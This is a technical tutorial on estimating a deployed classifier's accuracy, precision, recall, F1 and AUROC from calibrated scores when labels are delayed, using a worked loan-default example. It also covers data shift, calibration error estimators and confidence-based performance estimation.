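# Estimating a Classifier's Performance on Unlabelled Production Data from Calibrated Scores

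## Judging a deployed classifier before its labels arrive

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loans that will default and loans that will not. Its developers measure its performance on cases whose true class, or label, they already know. They can't repeat this check after deployment because new cases arrive without labels, and the new cases may differ from the old ones. Performance estimation is the attempt to infer how well the classifier works on the new cases from their inputs, the classifier's outputs and the older labelled cases. One family of methods relies on the classifier's probability scores. These scores must be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8, for example, turn out positive.

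The methods use two sets of data. The reference data are labelled cases that the developers kept out of training, and the production data are the unlabelled cases that the classifier now receives.

### Why labels come late, or never

How long labels take to arrive depends on the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. For loans, the delay depends partly on how the lender defines default. *DeRisk* (2023), which presents a credit-risk model, describes the labels lenders choose from. A short-term label might count a borrower as defaulting if one of the first three instalments is more than 30 days overdue. A long-term label is based on whether any instalment was more than 5, 15 or 30 days overdue in the past 12 months. Under a 12-month rule, a lender can label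 a loan bad as soon as a payment is late enough, but can't label it good until the loan is a year old.

A lender that counts every loan that has not yet defaulted as a good one will underestimate defaults among recent loans, which have had less time to default. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, trained default classifiers on such provisional labels, using data on 4.2 million mortgages. For the six most recent years of lending, the classifiers predicted default rates that were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. So when recent loans seem to default less, the borrowers may be safer or the loans may just be young.

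Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts, so the model's own decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. Medical labels can also be missing for some groups more than others. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who find it easier to attend appointments and so may be more likely to be labelled. Accuracy measured only on the labelled cases is then the accuracy for a different population from the one the classifier scores.

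### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the probability that the case is positive, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a lender's model predicts default, the positive class, with a threshold of 0.5. The model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, equally often, so it flags every applicant scored 0.8 and passes every applicant scored 0.2. In the reference data, 80% of applicants scored 0.8 defaulted, as did 20% of those scored 0.2.

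Out of 1,000 reference cases, the results fall into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.8) | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) |
| Passed (score 0.2) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 400 true negatives (TN) |

The usual performance metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
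- Precision, the share of flagged cases that really were positive: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, the share of positive cases that the model flagged: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

All four come to 80% here because the numbers are symmetrical. In practice they differ because defaults are rare. *DeRisk* gives the minority class's share of such data as 10% or even 1%. If 1% of borrowers default, a model that never flags anyone has 99% accuracy and zero recall, so a lender who could estimate only accuracy would learn little from the estimate.

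### One window and the long run

Monitoring produces one estimate for each batch of production cases, called a window. A window might be a day's applications or a fixed number of them. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) used windows of 2,000 cases in its main tests.

Realised performance is the value the metric would have on the window if its labels were known. Long-run performance is the value the metric would approach as more cases of the same kind arrived. The two differ by chance because a window contains a limited number of cases. If the lender's classifier has a long-run accuracy of 80% and the cases are independent, its realised accuracy on a 2,000-case window has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. With 100 cases, the standard error is 4 points, and a realised accuracy of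 74% would not be unusual.

A dip in accuracy over one window can be due to chance, so it does not by itself show that a model has got worse. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a fixed, deterministic model in a properly working system can show a lasting change in performance only if the data have changed. Because of chance variation, even a perfect estimate of long-run accuracy will miss the realised figure by roughly the standard error, so any fair test of an estimator has to allow for an error of that size.

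### Three ways the data can change

Write x for a case's inputs and y for its label. The distribution that produces the cases, p(x, y), splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

In the first version, we draw an applicant and then consider how likely that applicant is to default. In the second, we decide whether the case is a defaulter or a repayer and then draw an applicant of that type. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) uses these factors to separate three kinds of shift.

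In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y | x) does not, so any given input has the same probability of a positive label as before. For example, a model that diagnoses disease from symptoms might be trained on an unrepresentative group of patients and then used on the whole population. This is covariate shift if patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the disease in both groups.

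Concept shift is the reverse, in which p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Fraud is the standard example because fraudsters adapt. A payment pattern that was innocent last year may indicate theft this year, even though it is no more common.

Label shift is defined by factorising the joint distribution as p(y)p(x | y). The share of positives, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but its symptoms don't change. Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift because the mix of inputs usually changes in both. But covariate shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged, whereas in an epidemic a patient with a given fever is more likely to have the disease than before.

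Label shift can also change a metric substantially even when the classifier recognises each class as well as before. Suppose the share of defaulters among the lender's applicants fell from 50% to 10%, while the model still caught 80% of defaulters and passed 80% of the rest. Of 1,000 applicants, it would flag 80 defaulters and 180 good borrowers. Precision would drop from 80% to 31% and F1 from 80% to 44%, while recall and accuracy would stay at 80%. Accuracy stays the same here only because the model is equally good on both classes. As Prati and de Faria note, a change in the share of positives generally changes accuracy, precision and F1.

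Real changes can mix all three kinds. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same data can imply different error rates under different assumptions, so any estimator has to rely on an assumption about which kinds of change are present. Methods that correct calibrated scores for a change in the inputs assume covariate shift.

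Under covariate shift, one function describes the whole change. It is the density ratio:

w(x) = p_production(x) / p_reference(x)

If a type of applicant makes up 2% of the reference data and 6% of the production data, its density ratio w(x) is 3. A ratio below 1 means the type has become rarer, and a type that never occurs in the reference data has no density ratio. Estimating w(x) requires inputs from both periods but no labels, though it can be hard to do well with many features.

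### What drift detection leaves out

Without labels, the usual fallback is drift detection, which compares production inputs with reference inputs and raises an alarm when they differ enough. It takes little compute and can catch a broken data feed, but it is a poor guide to performance.

Some drift alarms are just sampling noise. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the reference distribution, so there was no drift. One detector tested was the population stability index, which compares histograms of a feature and is common in credit scoring. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard detector, raised alarms on less than one day at every batch size. Larger batches and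 better tests therefore fix most of this problem.

Another problem remains, which is that a real shift does not always lower accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured the accuracy of a pretrained model for tabular data before and after 14 shifts. In census data where the task was to predict income, moving from men to women raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. Among credit-card clients, moving from university graduates to people with postgraduate degrees lowered it slightly, from 84.7% to 81.9%. In a forest-cover dataset, moving from low to high ground lowered it from 90.4% to 6.9%. One of the detectors they tried, a general test of whether two samples share a distribution, raised an alarm on essentially every window of all three, so a monitoring team with only that alarm could not have known whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

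The reason is visible in an identity that Nguyen and colleagues prove. Let *error* be 1 for a case the classifier gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right. Under covariate shift their result reads:

reference accuracy − production accuracy = average over the reference distribution of (w(x) − 1) × error

The error term is zero wherever the classifier is right, so a change in w(x) affects accuracy only through the cases the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy falls if those cases become more common and rises if they become rarer. A drift detector adds up changes across all cases, and it has no production labels to separate the ones the classifier gets right from the ones it gets wrong. Two shifts of the same size can therefore move accuracy in opposite directions.

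Ranking shifts by size doesn't reliably help either. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, scored nine shifts in road-traffic data by how far the readings had moved, then checked the error of two pretrained forecasting models. Error stayed level or fell in seven of the nine. In one dataset, the shift with the lowest score, from weekdays to weekends, raised error the most, by up to 29%. Part of the explanation is specific to these models, which are forecasters rather than classifiers and rescale each input before using it, removing much of what the score measures. Even so, a monitoring team that investigated the largest shifts in that dataset first would have reached the most harmful one last.

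Detectors can also miss real problems. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation that weakened the link between one input and the label in 20 steps. Two standard tests on the variables involved never reached their alarm thresholds. This is expected under concept shift, where the inputs can look the same while their relationship to the label changes.

Even a correct drift alarm does not measure the change in a classifier's performance. Białek and colleagues point out that a distance between distributions does not translate into points of accuracy or F1, and gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Teams that treat every alarm as a loss of performance risk paying for retraining they did not need, a concern Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues also raise. The lender wants an estimate of the metric itself.

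### The lender's problem

The lender's applicants are either salaried or self-employed, and in the reference data the two groups are equally common at each score. Among applicants scored 0.8, 90% of the salaried and 70% of the self-employed defaulted, which averages to the 80% given earlier. Among those scored 0.2, 10% of the salaried and 30% of the self-employed defaulted, which averages to 20%.

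Then the lender starts advertising to small traders. The model still gives its two scores equally often, but at each score 90% of applicants are now self-employed. Nothing else has changed, so this is pure covariate shift. For example, a self-employed applicant scored 0.8 still has a 70% chance of defaulting.

| Score | Group | Default rate | Share of reference data | Share of production data | w(x) |
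|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Salaried | 90% | 25% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Self-employed | 70% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | Salaried | 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Self-employed | 30% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |

A detector that monitors employment status would raise an alarm immediately, but one that monitors the scores would not, because their distribution hasn't changed. The labels needed to measure the model's current accuracy won't arrive for a year. A real lender has dozens of features and messier data, but this example is small enough that anyone can check a method's answer by hand. The model was right 80% of the time on the reference data, and the task is to estimate its accuracy now.

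## What calibration means and how its error is measured

The lender's two scores match the default rates in the reference data exactly. Few classifiers produce scores this reliable from training alone, so anyone estimating performance from scores has to check the match first and usually correct the scores.

### Perfect and approximate calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

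P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

where Y is the label and 1 means positive. The condition concerns all the cases that share a score, so a single applicant who is scored 0.8 and repays does not violate it. Meteorologists made this kind of check long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a table from 1920 that covers 123 rain forecasts. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, rain followed 8, or 53%. The forecasts in that range look slightly low, though with only 15 of them the difference could easily be chance.

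Real classifiers meet the condition only approximately. Białek and colleagues call a classifier α-approximately calibrated if

Σ P(score = v) × |P(Y = 1 | score = v) − v| ≤ α

where the sum runs over every score v that the classifier can give. Suppose the default rates had been 74% at a score of 0.8 and 24% at 0.2. The gaps would be 6 and 4 points, each would apply to half the applicants, and the sum would be 0.05. Both probabilities in the formula depend on which cases the classifier receives, so a classifier can be calibrated on one population and miscalibrated on another.

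### From a score to the probability of being right

The score is the probability that a case is positive, but accuracy depends on the probability that the decision is correct. If the lender flags an applicant scored s, the decision is correct with probability s, and if the lender passes the applicant, it is correct with probability 1 − s. With a threshold of 0.5, the probability of a correct decision is always the larger of s and 1 − s, which is called the confidence and is never below 0.5. With other thresholds, it can be lower than the confidence. For example, a lender who flags everyone above 0.3 will flag an applicant scored 0.4, and that decision has a 40% chance of being correct, although the confidence is 60%.

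Much research on calibration covers only confidence. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Priors with Experience*, define a "hit" variable that is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the hit rate, so that 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 are hits. Using only confidence and hits reduces a problem with any number of classes to a binary one, but it loses information even with only two classes.

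Suppose a lender gives two equal groups of applicants default scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second default. The lender predicts default for the first group and repayment for the second, so every decision has a confidence of 0.8. These predictions are right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, which averages to 80%, so confidence is perfectly calibrated even though both scores are 10 points too low. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two kinds of calibration as equivalent for binary problems, but in this example only confidence is calibrated. An accuracy estimate based on these scores would be correct, but a precision estimate would be 10 points too low. Estimating the whole confusion matrix requires calibrated scores for the positive class.

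### Expected calibration error and its binned estimates

The left-hand side of Białek and colleagues' condition is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap over the whole population of cases the classifier might receive. Some authors average the squared gap instead, which gives the ℓ2 version.

To calculate ECE exactly, one would need to know the share of positives at every score. Most classifiers give so many different scores that hardly any two cases share one. The usual solution is to group nearby scores into bins and compute

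estimated ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of positives in bin − average score in bin|

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and five bins of equal width:

| Scores in bin | Cases | Average score | Positives | Share of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
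| Above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Above 0.8, to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Weighting each bin's gap by the number of cases in the bin gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.19, and more than half of that comes from the fourth bin.

The bins can instead hold equal numbers of cases, so that no bin's gap is calculated from only two or three. Dong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this version more stable. But the ECE still depends on the choice of bins. For the same 30 cases, it is 0.15 with two equal-width bins, 0.19 with two equal-size bins, and 0.24 with a separate bin for each of the 12 distinct scores.

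### Gaps that cancel and gaps that aren't there

Wide bins make the estimate of calibration error too low because opposite errors cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.75 and 85% of them are positive, while the other half have a score of 0.85 and 75% of them are positive. The average score and the share of positives are both 80%, so the bin shows no gap, although every score in it is wrong by 10 percentage points.

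Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, apart from sampling error, binning can only lower the measured error. For any set of bins, they show, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 held-out images. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

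Small samples instead bias the estimate upward. The lender's classifier has a true ECE of zero. But in a sample of 50 applicants, with 25 at each score, the observed default rates would differ from 80% and 20% by chance, and the estimated ECE would average about 6 points. With 1,000 applicants, it would still average about 1.4 points. Adding bins increases the bias because each bin then holds fewer cases. For the squared version of ECE, Kumar and colleagues show that the bias is roughly proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of cases.

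Part of this bias can be removed. A debiased estimator from meteorology subtracts from each bin's squared gap the amount that chance alone would be expected to produce:

(share of positives × share of negatives) / (cases in bin − 1)

With B bins, the number of cases required grows with √B for the corrected estimator and with B for the uncorrected one. The corrected estimator still misses gaps that cancel inside a bin.

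### Better estimators and confidence intervals

No estimator can measure calibration error accurately for every classifier and dataset. If the scores cover a continuous range, the true share of positives could rise and fall between the scores that appear in the sample. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that when the scores cover an interval around 0.5, any estimator of the average squared gap has an average error of at least 0.125 on some distribution of data, however many cases it uses.

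ECE can also jump when the scores barely change, as *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) discusses. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to everyone in a population that is half positive. Its ECE is zero. If the score of every positive case then falls to 0.499 and that of every negative case rises to 0.501, each score has changed by only 0.001, but the ECE is now 0.501, because everyone scored 0.499 is positive and everyone scored 0.501 is negative.

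Such cases are contrived, and two recent estimators work well when the gap changes gradually with the score. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score, subtract each score from its label, and multiply each difference by the next case's difference. The average of these products estimates the average squared gap. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same score, so a real gap affects both, while their chance errors are independent and tend to average out. The estimate needs no bins and on average never exceeds the true value.

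The absolute gap is easier to estimate than it looks, because one only has to know whether each score is too high or too low. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a fitted curve to estimate that direction and the labels to estimate the size of the gap. Getting the direction wrong does little harm where the gap is small.

A single estimate of ECE is hard to interpret because it will almost never be exactly zero, even for a calibrated model. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, construct intervals for the average squared gap. This is difficult because, as the sample grows, the random error in the debiased estimate shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Their interval allows for both cases, provided that the share of positives varies smoothly with the score. In their experiments, intervals from the bootstrap, a resampling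 method commonly used for error bars in this field, contained the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was small.

If the interval includes zero, the model may be calibrated, or there may be too few cases to show that it isn't. A lender who plans to rely on the scores should look at the upper end of the interval. ECE is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap, so an upper limit of 0.0004 on the average squared gap gives an upper limit of 2 percentage points on ECE.

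### Calibration maps

When scores are miscalibrated, developers can fit a calibration map, a function that converts each raw score into a better probability, without changing the classifier. Four maps are standard, and they differ in how much they assume about the shape of the error. Two work on the logit of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.

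Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number t, the temperature. With t = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. It can correct a classifier whose scores are all too extreme or all too cautious. It cannot correct one whose scores are all too high, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. It needs the least data because it has only one parameter to fit.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope w and an offset b:

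calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−wz − b))

John Platt designed Platt scaling for support vector machines, whose outputs z are distances from a decision boundary, not probabilities. Its logistic curve is exactly right if the outputs within each class follow normal distributions with equal variance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that the method suits support vector machines and boosted trees, whose errors tend to have this S shape. If z is already a probability, the curve pushes scores away from the middle, which is the wrong correction for an overconfident classifier. In Silva Filho and colleagues' tests, this made a neural network's calibration worse in several ranges. For probabilities, the logit is a more natural choice of z.

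Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It goes through the cases in order of score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the share of positives falls. If four equal-sized groups have shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the middle two merge and both get 0.45. Because it assumes so little, isotonic regression is more prone to overfitting. It can also assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the score range.

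Histogram binning assumes no particular shape for the calibration curve. It replaces every score in a bin with the share of positives observed there, so each bin needs enough cases of its own. Where the true share is 80%, a bin needs 400 cases for a standard error of 2 percentage points, and ten such bins would need 4,000. According to Kumar and colleagues, the number of cases needed to reach a calibration error of ε grows as B/ε² for histogram binning with B bins. For maps with a few parameters, it grows as 1/ε², if one of the curves in the family fits. As a compromise, they propose fitting a smooth curve first and then averaging its values within bins. With 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class, this gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning.

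In the largest comparison so far, *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and smooth curves did better than methods based on bins. How flexible the curve should be depends on how much data is available. On 104 binary datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that curves with more parameters were no better when there were few calibration cases, but a quadratic curve gained an advantage as the number grew.

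Whatever the map, developers should fit it on cases that the classifier did not see in training. If a classifier has partly memorised its training data, nearly all the past applicants it scores at 0.99 may have defaulted, while only 85% of new applicants with that score do. A map fitted on the training data would leave the 0.99 unchanged. If labelled data are scarce, Platt's solution is to split them into three parts, train on two and score the third, then repeat until every part has been scored. This produces three classifiers, each with its own map, and their outputs are averaged to give the final probability.

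Checking the calibration map requires more data, separate from the cases used to fit it. On the fitting cases, histogram binning has an estimated ECE of zero when measured in its own bins, because it sets each bin's output to the share of positives in that bin.

### Calibrated scores can be uninformative

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating positives from negatives. Half the lender's reference applicants defaulted, so a model that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish one applicant from another. This is why Berta and colleagues did not rank maps by ECE. A map could reduce ECE to zero by replacing every score with the base rate, the overall share of positives.

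Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. A model that gives 0.6 to every defaulter and 0.4 to every good borrower makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its ECE is 0.4.

A calibrated score doesn't have to be the right probability for any individual. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 60% risk of cancer. These patients could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The average is still 60%, so the model passes every test of calibration.

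### Grouping loss and the Brier score

The Brier score captures what ECE misses. It is the average squared difference between the score and the label, so lower is better. Let S be the score, C the share of positives among all cases with that score, and Q the true probability given everything in the case's inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, set out how the Brier score splits into three parts:

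average of (S − Y)² = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The first part is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. The third is uncertainty that no model using the same inputs could remove.

In the loan example, the true probabilities are 90% and 70% at the upper score and 10% and 30% at the lower one. The table compares the lender's model with two variants. One gives every applicant a score of 0.5, and the other sorts applicants the same way as the lender's model but gives overconfident scores of 0.95 and 0.05.

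| Scores given | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.1825 |

A calibration map could turn the overconfident model into the lender's model. It could not improve the model that gives everyone 0.5, because a map uses only the score and would give all those applicants the same new score. Reducing grouping loss requires a score that uses more of the information in the inputs.

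Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration loss because Q is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing the cases that share a score into regions and comparing the share of positives in each. Splitting the lender's applicants by employment would reveal the full loss of 0.01, while splitting them by something unrelated to default would reveal none. If the scores must be binned first, the estimate needs a correction, because merging different scores creates grouping loss that the original classifier did not have. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

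A loss of 0.01 is small beside a Brier score of 0.16, but it represents a 20-point difference in default rates between salaried and self-employed applicants at each of the lender's scores. ECE on the reference data is zero because the two groups are equally common at each score, and the scores are 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for the other, so the errors cancel. Multicalibration, a stricter condition, would rule out this cancellation. The lender's model doesn't satisfy it, and nine in ten of the lender's new applicants are self-employed.

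## Computing an estimated metric from calibrated scores

Without labels, the lender can't count the cases in each cell of the confusion matrix, but calibrated scores give the expected counts. For example, each applicant flagged with a score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive. The lender then applies the usual formulas to the four totals to estimate the metrics.

### Counting in fractions

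Let s be a case's calibrated score. A flagged case adds s to the true positives and 1 − s to the false positives. A passed case adds s to the false negatives and 1 − s to the true negatives. The table shows this calculation for five cases with a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Decision | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Flag | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 0.8 | Flag | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| 0.6 | Flag | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
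| 0.3 | Pass | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | Pass | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The estimated metrics are:

- Accuracy: (2.3 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.78
- Precision: 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.7) = 0.77
- Recall: 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.4) = 0.85
- F1: 2 × 2.3 / (2 × 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.81

This method is called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). Its accuracy estimate simplifies to the average probability that a decision is correct. This average has an older name, average confidence. For the five cases, it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.78, as before.

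The lender flags applicants by raw score, but the sums use the calibrated score. If calibration turns a raw score of 0.55 into 0.45, the lender still flags the applicant, and the case adds 0.45 to the true positives and 0.55 to the false positives. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues, 2022), an early published use of CBPE, estimates F1 for classifiers that pick out quasars. Its formulas compare the calibrated score with the threshold, which gives the same counts as comparing the raw score only if calibration moves no score across the threshold.

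CBPE comes from NannyML, a company that makes an open-source library for monitoring models. According to NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, the library first checks whether the scores need calibrating. It splits the reference data in three ways, fits an isotonic map on one part of each split, and measures the ECE on the other part with and without the map. It calibrates the scores only if the map lowers the average ECE. One limit of the method, according to the same page, is that the estimated accuracy can't fall below 50% if the classifier flags every case with a probability above 50%. A classifier that did worse than that would have badly miscalibrated scores.

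### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Nonparametric Bayes error estimation using unclassified samples*, Fukunaga and Kessell (1973) estimated error rates from unlabelled cases. They used labelled cases to estimate the risk of error at each unlabelled test case, then averaged those risks. Later authors called this kind of method the posterior probability estimator, and it is the subject of *Error rate estimation on the basis of posterior probabilities* (1980).

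The statistics package SAS also estimates error rates from class probabilities. SAS's *The DISCRIM Procedure* gives the overall error rate as one minus the average of each case's highest class probability, which is one minus average confidence. Its error rate for a single class differs from CBPE's because it divides by the number of cases the user expects in that class. Suppose a lender expects half of 100 applicants to default, and the model flags 70 of them, each with a score of 0.8. The formula divides the 56 expected true positives by 50, so the estimated recall is 112%. SAS warns that the corresponding error rate, one minus recall, can be negative. CBPE avoids this by dividing by the sum of all the scores in the window, which is never smaller than the sum over the flagged cases.

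In machine learning, average confidence dates from 2017, when researchers proposed it as a baseline for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Białek and colleagues recount that it has since become the standard baseline for estimating accuracy without labels. In 2025, Kivimäki and colleagues published a proof that average confidence gives unbiased estimates under perfect calibration, and they extended the proof to the confusion matrix in their paper on CBPE.

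### Averages and ratios

Accuracy is an average over cases, each worth 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Precision is the same average over the flagged cases only. Białek and colleagues call metrics of this kind composable. To estimate one, they average the following quantity over the cases:

s × m(decision, 1) + (1 − s) × m(decision, 0)

Here m is the case's value under each possible label, 1 or 0. The same expression works for costs. If a false positive costs the lender 1 unit and a false negative costs 10, the five cases above have an expected total cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.7 units.

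Recall and F1 don't fit this pattern. The lender knows how many applicants it flagged but not how many will default, so the denominator of recall, TP + FN, is itself uncertain. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so dividing the expected counts gives only an approximation. These are the shortcut formulas:

recall ≈ (sum of s over flagged cases) / (sum of s over all cases)

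F1 ≈ 2 × (sum of s over flagged cases) / (sum of s over all cases + number flagged)

Computing the exact expected value requires going through every possible combination of true positives and false negatives. The five cases have 12 combinations, from 0 to 3 true positives and from 0 to 2 false negatives. Weighting the recall for each combination by that combination's probability gives an expected recall of 0.871, compared with 0.852 from the shortcut. For F1, the exact value is 0.793 and the shortcut gave 0.807. There is a 0.5% chance that none of the five cases is positive, which leaves recall undefined. The 0.871 figure uses Kivimäki and colleagues' convention of setting recall to zero in that event.

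These gaps of one or two points shrink quickly as the window grows. For each window size from 10 to 1,000, Kivimäki and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of scores, each from a different randomly chosen distribution, and compared the shortcuts with the exact values. The average error was below 0.001 with 100 cases. They recommend the exact calculation for small windows, and the shortcuts for windows of about 500 or more if the user doesn't need an interval.

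That advice is less safe when positives are rare. The proof behind the shortcuts assumes that the numbers of flagged and passed cases both grow with the window, but a large window can still contain very few flagged cases. Suppose a lender receives 500 applicants, flags 5 with a score of 0.7 and passes 495 with a score of 0.01. The shortcut gives a recall of 41.4%, while the exact expected value is 43.5%. This two-point error is about the same as the error for five ordinary cases, although this window is a hundred times larger.

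### Estimating AUROC

Some metrics, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), don't depend on a single threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the classes completely, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

NannyML estimates AUROC by using every distinct score in the window as a threshold in turn. At each threshold it computes the expected confusion matrix, and from that the true positive rate, which is recall, and the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN). For the same five cases:

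| Threshold | TP | FP | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If we plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, starting from zero, and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.84.

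This estimate is too low for such a small window. The expected AUROC over all possible labels of the five cases, excluding the two outcomes where every label is the same, is 0.89. The sweep gives a lower value because it treats each case as partly positive and partly negative, so it compares the case with itself and scores the comparison as a tie. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the window size. With 500 cases and a similar mix of scores, it would be about 0.05 percentage points.

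### Intervals from the Poisson binomial distribution

To show how far the realised metric is likely to be from its expected value, CBPE treats each label as the toss of a biased coin whose probability of heads is the score. The number of true positives among the flagged cases then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which generalises the binomial distribution to independent trials with different probabilities of success.

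The number of correct decisions follows the same kind of distribution. For the five cases, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, it is:

| Correct decisions | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27.2% | 42.7% | 23.7% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

A window of 100 cases has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of outcomes, too many to list, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the exact distribution almost instantly. Recall and F1 take more computation because they depend on both the true positives and the false negatives. The true positives come from the flagged cases and the false negatives from the passed ones, so the two counts are independent, and the probability of any pair of counts is the product of their separate probabilities. The program goes through all the pairs and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same value of the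 metric. With 1,000 flagged and 1,000 passed cases, there are about a million pairs.

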